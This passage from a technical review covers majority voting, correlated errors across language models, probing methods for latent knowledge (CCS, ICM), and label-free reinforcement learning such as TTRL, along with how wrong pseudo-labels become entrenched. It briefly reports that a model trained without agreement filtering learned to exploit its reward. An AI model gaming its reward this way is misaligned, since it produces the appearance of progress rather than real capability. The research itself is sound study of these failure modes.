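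The rest may come from how the data was collected, since the 53 participants wrote their own prompts and the model's preferences may have varied with the wording. When Zhang and colleagues sampled five Qwen and Gemma models with a fixed procedure, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. They can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the procedure. The method also doesn't explain where a preference for a wrong answer comes from.

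### Votes across different models

Models from different companies also make overlapping errors, so they are not fully independent jurors in Condorcet's sense. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14 (71%). Given how often each model chose each letter, chance alone would have produced a match on 38% of them.

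*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed hundreds of models on public leaderboards and found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. According to a figure cited by Zhang and colleagues, two models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. This is partly because some models are related, for example when one is built on another. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

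When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that, on average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so most of the questions the vote got wrong had been answered correctly by at least one model.

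The overlap also appears when models forecast the probability of future events. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters would. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 is therefore equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

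### Coherence between different answers

Asking related questions can expose errors that resampling misses. If a model places a cup to the left of a plate, the plate to the left of a jug, and the jug to the left of the cup, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Eleven objects in a row form 55 pairs, so there are 2⁵⁵ ways to choose which object in each pair is further left. Only 11! of these, or about one in 900 million, describe a possible order.

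*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on relations of this kind among 11 to 51 objects. No model was completely consistent, but when errors were sparse, resolving the contradictions recovered the true relations. This works because each wrong answer conflicts with several right ones. A systematic mistake may cause no contradictions, however. If a model reversed all 55 answers, it would describe the mirror image of the row and still be consistent.

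### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for coherence in a model's internal activity instead of its text. A model trained to imitate people may repeat a common misconception even if its internal activity contains information about the truth. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), is meant to extract that information without labels.

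It turns each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a statement x⁺ that ends in "Yes" and a statement x⁻ that ends in "No". The model processes both, and CCS records the activity of its internal units. From each record it subtracts the average for all statements with the same ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't themselves separate the two groups. A small classifier known as a probe then turns each record into a probability p that the statement is true. The model stays fixed, and training adjusts only the probe, to minimize the average of

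[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero, so the second term penalizes indecision. The second term is 0.25 for that probe and 0.01 for one that gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues began prompts with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities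 and reported the better one.

### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. Take any property a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe that gives h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻ makes the first term of the loss (h − h)², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. A probe for even letter counts can therefore do as well as a perfect probe for truth. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that given any CCS probe and any way of sorting the questions, some probe with the same loss sorts them that way.

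These proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews and training probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The probes were supposed to separate positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

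Another experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and said at random that she thought a review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third test, on sorting texts by topic, Alice's opinion was only implied. The examples showed her giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes answered as Alice would have. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

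Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS mostly agreed with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data varies most, without using logical consistency. This suggests that much of CCS's success came from truth happening to be prominent in the data. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly notes that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the statements, the one between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

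Burns has argued that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. They concede, however, that their probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs at all. In the movie-review test, a probe could have got the same result by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

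### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues replaced the yes-no constraint with a stronger test in Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the label search behind the assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM scores a whole set of labels D by

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where P is the probability that the model gives to label yᵢ for example xᵢ after seeing the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts. A property such as even letter counts would usually score badly, because a model can't easily work out the rule from other examples and apply it to a new one.

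Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−δ/T), where T shrinks during the search. Early on, the search can therefore move away from a poor set of labels, and later it accepts almost only improvements.

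Wen and colleagues tested ICM on judging solutions to GSM8K word problems, claims from TruthfulQA (a set of questions about common misconceptions), and pairs of assistant responses from the Alpaca dataset. They used versions of Meta's Llama 3. The table compares ICM with CCS, with labels from ten votes by GPT-4o, and with the labels that came with each dataset.

| Task | CCS | GPT-4o votes | ICM | Dataset labels |
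|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA claims | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca responses | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM came close to the correct labels on the first two tasks. On Alpaca it did better than the dataset's labels. Those labels came from one person per pair, while the test labels combined the votes of four people. To check whether the models were simply tolerant of bad labels, the researchers made other label sets that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. Those sets gave clearly worse results.

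The penalty for contradictions mattered most on Alpaca. Without it, the search almost always gave every Alpaca pair the same label, while the harm on TruthfulQA was only moderate. The search still worked when all the initial labels were wrong, with a moderate loss of accuracy, because later steps could correct them.

ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model, as its failure on the poems about the sun showed. Wen and colleagues add that people would still have to check whether a model interprets a principle as intended. They also couldn't rule out that Llama had been trained on some of the benchmark data, although the examples for the Claude assistant were certainly new to its model.

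*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested label-free methods on data where another feature is more prominent than the truth. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. On online comments, most methods tracked toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked only about explicitness. This problem is more serious than the one with the sun poems because labels that follow political leaning can look reasonable on many statements. With the sun poems, anyone with a few correct labels would see that accuracy was at chance level.

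*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for why these methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to a set of behaviours. Favouring coherent behaviour is like favouring simple explanations in statistics, except that "simple" means easy for the pretrained model to predict. Since that model learned from an enormous amount of text, its predictions are usually a good guide. On this account, the supervision comes from the earlier training data, so a misconception that is common there may be coherent too.

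### When agreement is informative

Agreement is evidence for an answer only if right answers attract it more often than wrong ones do. In terms of odds, it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

P(agreement | right) / P(agreement | wrong)

In Ding's GPQA results, GPT-4.1's majority answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when agreement reached 80%. By a rough calculation, strong agreement multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.2. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 58% to 72%, multiplying the odds by about 1.9. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 63% to 80%, multiplying the odds by about 2.3.

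The factor is large when a model's errors are scattered. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can be wrong in many ways, while GPQA questions have only three wrong options. For every model and prompt that Ding tested in the GPT-4.1 family, agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA, although the models were less accurate on AIME. The two benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of options may not fully explain the result.

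For agreement to be evidence, the outputs also have to be produced under conditions that vary whatever might be causing the error. For example, shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question can expose a model's habit of avoiding option D. Agreement from a second model adds little evidence if that model learned the same misconception, as does passing a consistency check that the likely errors would also pass.

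Votes alone can't show whether the most common answer is wrong, so checking these conditions requires some correct labels, though a rough test needs only a modest number. Checking 100 randomly chosen high-agreement answers will usually give an accuracy within about ten percentage points of the true figure, provided the questions are of the same kind as those the model will face.

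## Using the majority answer as the reward

Researchers first used majority votes to choose an answer, then to choose training examples, and, since 2025, to set rewards in reinforcement learning. At each stage, the vote influenced the model more, and how a method handled narrow votes mattered more.

### From choosing an answer to choosing training examples

In the 2022 study that introduced voting, Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to responses to which the model assigned a higher probability. With PaLM on GSM8K, weighting by length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for a plain count. The adjusted probabilities of right and wrong solutions were so similar that the weights made little difference. Voting also helped weak models less, raising the accuracy of the 20-billion-parameter UL2 only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

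In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used majority votes to select training data for PaLM. The model wrote 32 responses with step-by-step reasoning to each training question. The researchers kept all the responses that ended on the most frequent answer, right or wrong, and fine-tuned PaLM to reproduce them. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a single response rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, close to the 74.4% that the original model reached by majority vote. Majority-vote accuracy rose to 82.1%, and a vote over five responses from the trained model was more accurate than a vote over 32 from the original. Training on the answers without the reasoning raised single-response accuracy only to 61.6%.

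Wrong majorities did limited damage here because the method trains on every response that gave the majority answer. A majority of 30 responses therefore adds six times as many training examples as a majority of five. On GSM8K, large majorities were usually right and wrong majorities were usually small, so most of the training text led to correct answers.

Fine-tuning of this kind raises the probability of majority answers but doesn't directly push against the others. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, added that push by training on pairs. For each question they took one response with the most common answer and one with the least common, then trained the model to widen the gap between their probabilities. Each pair counted in proportion to its margin,

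w = (votes for the chosen answer − votes for the rejected answer) / number of responses

The egg example has five votes for $18, two for $26 and one for $14, so the pair is an $18 response and the $14 response, with a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The researchers dropped questions where the top answer had less than half the votes, and raised that threshold in the second round. The table shows the accuracy of a single response from Llama 3 8B after two rounds.

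| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| Pairs chosen by vote | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Pairs chosen with correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Training on pairs chosen by vote gave accuracy within one percentage point of training on pairs chosen with the correct answers. Without the weights, accuracy on GSM8K after the first round was 58.5% instead of 61.0%. Requiring a larger share of the votes helped only up to a point. When the researchers required 70% of the votes on MATH in the first round, the pairs were more accurate, but fewer than 700 remained, and the trained model reached only 14.8%.

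### The TTRL algorithm

These earlier methods built a training set, trained on it, and repeated the process at most a few times. In TTRL, Zuo and colleagues sample new responses at every training step, so the votes change as the model does. For each question, a step works as follows:

1. Sample 64 responses from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each one.
3. Count the answers and take the most frequent as the pseudo-label.
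4. Keep 32 of the responses for training, which saves computation. Give each its majority-vote reward of 1 or 0.
5. Subtract the mean of these rewards and divide by their standard deviation, as in GRPO. The result is the response's advantage.
6. Use the advantages in a policy update.

Suppose all 16 responses in a smaller group are used for both the vote and the training. Four end on 70, three on 35, two on 60, and the other seven on seven different numbers. The pseudo-label is 70, so the four responses that end on 70 get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. Only a quarter of the responses support 70, which makes it a plurality, but papers on the subject usually call any winning answer the majority.

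The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each response that answered 70 has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update applies to the whole text of a response, so it reinforces all the reasoning that led to 70, including any mistakes. If the correct answer is 35, the three correct responses get the same −0.58 as the seven responses with stray numbers.

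### Why narrow majorities push hardest

The same calculation works for any group. If a share f of the responses match the pseudo-label, the mean reward is f and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The advantage of each matching response is

(1 − f) / √(f(1 − f)) = √((1 − f)/f)

and the advantage of each other response is −√(f/(1 − f)). The table gives the values for a group of 16.

| Matching responses | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other response | Sum over the matches |
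|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

A response in a majority of two is reinforced seven times as strongly as a response in a majority of 14. Subtracting the mean reduces a reward only slightly when few responses receive it. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the rewards are the same, then enlarges the result.

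With a ground-truth reward, if only two of 16 responses solve a hard problem, a strong push toward those two is useful because the model rarely solves it. With a majority-vote reward, a small share of responses behind the majority answer also makes the pseudo-label less reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and warns that a few responses with the same wrong answer can dominate the update and lead the model to settle on that answer too early.

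The last column of the table qualifies the objection. Two responses with an advantage of 2.65 each have the same total as 14 with 0.38 each, and an even split has a higher total. A narrow majority therefore gets a push of ordinary size overall, concentrated on very little text. This is still a large change from the earlier methods. In Huang and colleagues' training set, a majority of 14 would have supplied seven times as many examples as a majority of two, and Prasad and colleagues would have discarded the majority of two.

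In a group this scattered, the winning answer may also be arbitrary. If several answers tie for the most votes with two each, TTRL's sample code picks the one that appeared first.

### What TTRL achieved

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The table gives the average accuracy of a single response before and after training.

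| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8% | 28.6 → 48.9% | 32.7 → 73.0% | 24.9 → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 32.6 → 59.3% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

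The gains on mathematics were large, although the AIME 2024 math test has only 30 problems. The gains on GPQA were small, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points. Models with little initial ability sometimes gained nothing. Mistral's Nemo model fell from 0.8% on AIME to zero, while a version of Llama that DeepSeek had already trained for long reasoning rose from 51.7% to 69.2%.

Wilson and colleagues cite a rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64 on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. The majority vote was about 20 points more accurate than a single response before training and about two points more accurate afterwards, so training gave single responses most of the benefit of voting. Single-response accuracy also rose past the original vote's 66.4%, to 83.4%, because the votes improved during training.

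Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each one separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems, compared with 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, and training cut that average to 624. A model that does worse on easier problems and writes such long responses is probably failing for reasons other than the mathematics, such as not stopping or not stating its answer in a form the program can extract. Majority voting is less sensitive to these failures, because the right answer can win even if many responses never reach an answer. The rise in maj@64 is therefore better evidence of improved problem-solving than the larger rise in single-response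 accuracy.

The gains were also smaller on harder problems, falling from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of prior knowledge about the harder problems.

"TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning" compares its method with ground-truth rewards by also training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the correct answers. Training on the test answers is normally forbidden, but here it gives a practical upper limit. TTRL's accuracy stayed close to that limit throughout training. On problems kept out of training, Wilson and colleagues found that models trained with ground-truth rewards still finished with higher majority accuracy.

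In later experiments, TTRL's results depended heavily on the benchmark. Yan and colleagues reran it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with half as many responses as the original study, using 32 for the vote and 16 for training. The model reached 85.7% on MATH-500, slightly more than in the original. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, it started at 10.1%, peaked at 14.5% and then deteriorated significantly. The same pattern appeared in Self-Rewarded Training, another 2025 method that uses the majority-vote reward.

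### Soft votes

The majority-vote reward gives every answer except the most common one the same low reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes it for discarding the differences among the losing answers, since a correct answer that narrowly loses the vote gets the same reward as a random mistake.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, use a softer vote in a method called Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). It sorts the G responses in a group into clusters with the same meaning, and rewards each response by the size of its cluster:

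r = (responses in the same cluster) / G

In the group of 16 above, a response ending on 70 gets a reward of 4/16, one ending on 35 gets 3/16, one ending on 60 gets 2/16, and one whose answer appears only once gets 1/16. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.4, +0.6, −0.2 and −1.0. The soft vote therefore raises the probability of 35, whereas the majority-vote reward gave it an advantage of −0.58. But even if 35 is correct, 70 still gains more.

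The average of these rewards is Σ p², where p is each answer's share of the group, so EMPO directly rewards the agreement in the general objective. Like that objective, it can favour a unanimous wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore skip questions whose answers are very scattered or already nearly unanimous.

Training with EMPO on 20,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five other test sets from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for ground-truth rewards. EMPO's lead is not meaningful, because it comes entirely from three more problems solved on a 40-problem competition set.

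Clustering by meaning also makes voting possible for answers that aren't numbers. For questions in subjects such as physics and economics, a small language model judged whether two final answers meant the same thing. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for ground-truth rewards. But the untrained model reached 46.8% with five worked examples in its prompt, so much of the gain may have come from learning how to approach and format such questions.

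### Voting on questions the model wrote

TTRL still needs people to supply questions. Huang and colleagues tried to reduce that need in 2022 by having PaLM write new problems from ten real ones. Training on the majority answers to these problems raised GSM8K accuracy from 56.5% to 66.2%, compared with 73.5% for the real training questions.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, combined this idea with reinforcement learning. Their model starts with 500 problems, writes new ones in the same style at each step, and trains on them with the majority-vote reward. Filters remove problems that are too similar to existing ones, too long or short, or refer to pictures. Another filter keeps a problem only if

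lower bound ≤ share of responses with the majority answer ≤ upper bound

Filtering problems by how much the responses agree removes those with nearly unanimous answers, which teach the model little, and those where no answer is clearly the most common, which may have no answer. Without this filtering, the model learned to exploit the reward.

After one round of SeRL, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 48.6% on MATH-500, up from 47.6%. One round of training on 7,500 problems with ground-truth labels gave 49.7%. SeRL reached 52.6% after three rounds, but the ground-truth model had only one, so the later SeRL scores don't show that majority votes are better rewards than correct answers.

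R-Zero, another 2025 system, trains one model to write questions and another to solve them. As He and colleagues describe it, the question writer gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence is about 50%. In the table above, the matching responses also have the largest total advantage at an even split. The majority answer is harder to trust there, however, because half of the responses disagree with it. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) points out a practical drawback: the solver has to attempt every candidate question before the system can decide whether to keep it. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human-written examples to R-Zero's loop to keep the questions grounded.

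### Rewards for confidence

Other methods skip the vote and reward a response for the confidence with which the model produced it. One such reward is negative token entropy,

r = −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ), summed over the n tokens of the response

where pₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t and H is its entropy. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the model puts all its probability on one token at every step.

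Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a related measure called self-certainty in a method named Intuitor:

r = (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

Here U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far pₜ is from it. With a four-token vocabulary, probabilities of 25% each give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. Unlike negative entropy, self-certainty has no upper limit, because it keeps rising as the unlikely tokens become less likely.

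Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH with three different rewards. The table shows the results on separate test questions, including two programming tests. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval tests whether it can predict what a short program will output.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
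| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most frequent answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On mathematics, models rewarded for matching the majority answer scored almost the same as models rewarded for matching the correct answer, and models rewarded for self-certainty scored two to three points lower. On programming, which was not part of this training, the self-certainty models did best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because self-certainty rewards the whole text of a response, not just the final answer.

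Confidence, unlike agreement, can be measured from a single response. But a model can be highly confident at every token of a wrong solution, with no second response to contradict it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PaLM's length-adjusted probabilities barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones, although counting how often each answer appeared did distinguish them. Results for confidence are more favourable on later models, but *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether raising average self-certainty gives lasting gains. Its method instead compares responses at several levels of certainty and uses those comparisons selectively.

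### Tasks without an answer to count

Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy for a program to extract and compare. Algebra is slightly harder, since 1/2 and 0.5 have to count as one answer. Long answers are difficult even when only one is correct. Prasad and colleagues trained on logic puzzles whose answer is a whole table, and two responses agreed only if every cell matched. Matches were so rare that, in the first round, the researchers accepted any answer that appeared twice among 16 responses.

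Open-ended writing can't be matched in this way because two good summaries of an article, two pieces of advice or two essays will almost never have the same wording. Proofs have the opposite problem, because every attempt to prove a given theorem ends on the same statement. A vote on the last line would be unanimous, so every advantage would be zero. Researchers can use agreement differently for computer programs, and Prasad and colleagues cite work that uses it to build test cases for checking code.

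EMPO's clustering partly addresses this limitation, but it compares short final answers rather than whole texts. Confidence rewards can be applied to any text, including an essay, because they don't depend on agreement with other outputs.

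## How a wrong answer becomes permanent on a single question

Majority-vote training takes a new vote at every step, so the right answer could in principle replace a wrong pseudo-label later. But each time the wrong answer wins, it becomes more likely to win the next vote, and after enough wins the right answer may hardly ever appear among the samples.

### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues worked out how far this process goes on a single question. They start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

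expected reward − b × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here measuring how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones. The number b sets the strength of the pull toward the starting model. Suppose the reward stays fixed during the update, and the majority answer's share of the probability goes from p to q. The smallest possible penalty for this change comes from scaling all the responses with the majority answer by one factor and all the others by another. The objective then depends only on q:

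q − b × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Setting its derivative to zero gives q/(1 − q) = e^(1/b) × p/(1 − p), which rearranges to

q = p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

A full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/b). This is about 2.7 for b = 1 and about 22,000 for b = 0.1, so when the pull is weak, one full update can make the model almost certain of the majority answer.

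In this example, b = 1, and a wrong answer starts with probability 0.40, the right answer with 0.35, and a third answer with 0.25. If the wrong answer wins every vote, full updates change the probabilities as follows.

| Full updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

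The right answer receives no reward for being a close second. Its probability shrinks by the same factor as the third answer's, so the ratio between them stays at 7 to 5. After three updates, the gap between the two leading answers has grown from five percentage points to 89. If those two answers had swapped places at the start, the right one would have finished at 0.93.

The gains compound because the "starting model" in this calculation is the model at the beginning of each update. If the penalty always pulled toward the original model instead, the optimal share for the wrong answer would stay at 0.64 however long training ran, and the right answer would keep about a fifth of the probability.

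The theorem describes what happens when such updates continue. It has two assumptions:

- The same answer wins every vote.
- Every update makes real progress, covering at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update.

Under these assumptions, the majority answer's probability converges to 1, whether or not it is right, and every other answer's converges to 0. Responses that end on the majority answer keep their relative probabilities from the starting model, so training doesn't favour better reasoning over worse reasoning that reaches the same answer.

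### Partial steps and single-question runs

A real training step follows the gradient once and stops well short of the full update. He and colleagues model this by letting each step cover a fraction s of the distance from p to q. With s = 0.1 and b = 1, the wrong answer in the example moves from 0.40 to only 0.424 in the first step, and it needs 39 steps instead of three to reach 0.93. Near the end, each step multiplies the remaining probability of the other answers by

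1 − s(1 − e^(−1/b))

This is 0.37 for full updates and 0.94 for s = 0.1. Smaller steps delay the result without changing it, as long as the same answer keeps winning.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 sampled responses per vote. The most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the responses. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and was between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. The most common answer never changed on any of the four problems. The rise was uneven, and on one problem the share went from 7% to 26% in the first 15 steps, then to 80% in the next five.

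A harsher test took one vote on each of 1,024 questions and reused those votes for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, meaning the model fully agreed with the fixed pseudo-labels, while accuracy on three separate competition benchmarks fell to zero. The theorem doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, because it covers only the question being trained on.

A larger set of single-question runs used 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems and the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. He et al. trained a fresh copy of the model on each problem for 100 steps, with eight responses per step. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, so these runs test a confidence reward rather than a vote. To track the model's preferred answer, they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

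On 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether the greedy answer was correct, and the model became more confident in that answer. Two of the other three problems went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. On the two that improved, the highest-reward response was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong. Greedy decoding follows a single path, so it can miss what a model's most confident complete responses have in common. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward response kept switching between right and wrong. Training on a wrong answer to one problem sometimes corrected the answer to another, but it mostly strengthened the model's existing preference on the problem it was trained on.

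### Rising agreement with no accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which it initially answered correctly 0.8% of the time. Nearly all of its pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training. The average share of responses giving the modal answer still rose steadily to nearly 100%, while accuracy on the benchmark fell to zero.

The fall was tiny because the model had less than one percentage point to lose. The rise in agreement is more informative, because anyone watching only that number would have thought the model was mastering the problems. All four training methods that Wang and colleagues compared collapsed with this model on this benchmark, including the one they designed to handle unreliable votes.

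Starting accuracy alone doesn't determine whether TTRL helps. On the same 30 problems, TTRL raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 6.1% to 17.4%, but on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

### The window in which the right answer survives

The theorem's first assumption is less likely than its second to hold in practice. He and colleagues used 1,024 responses per vote to make the winner stable, but TTRL normally uses 64. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.40, the right answer 0.35 and a third answer 0.25, the right answer would win roughly three in ten votes of that size by chance. Each win raises its probability, and a short run of them could put it in the lead. But one full update in favour of the wrong answer would raise that answer's probability to 0.64 and lower the right answer's to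 0.21, after which the right answer would almost never win.

The outcome therefore stays open for only a limited period. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for this period in real training runs. They followed individual problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500 as three models trained with TTRL, recording which answer won each vote and what share of the responses were correct.

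One analysis divides the typical decline of a right answer into three phases. In the first, the right answer and a plausible wrong one compete, and the pseudo-label changes often. In the second, the wrong answer wins the vote more often, and each win makes the right answer less likely. In the third, the pseudo-label stops changing and the right answer almost disappears from the samples.

The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Lin and colleagues selected the problems that the model got wrong by the end of training or on which its accuracy had dropped substantially. The right answer received about 58% of the votes on these problems early in training and almost none by the final third. Some decline was bound to appear because of how the researchers chose the problems. The high starting share is the more important finding, since it means the right answer often had the most votes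 before it lost them.

How often the pseudo-label changes can help show that a wrong answer has become permanent, even when the correct answer isn't available. Lin and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of recent steps, usually the last five, in which a problem's majority answer changed. In the Llama runs, 41.1% of responses were correct while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% were correct after it had fallen. But the flip rate also falls when the right answer becomes permanent, so a low rate shows only that the majority answer has settled.

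The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why the right answer rarely returns. When 93% of the responses give the wrong answer, each of them gets an advantage of only +0.27, while each remaining correct response gets −3.6. As correct responses become rarer, GRPO penalizes each one more heavily. Once all the sampled responses agree, the question produces no update, so the model changes only through training on other questions.

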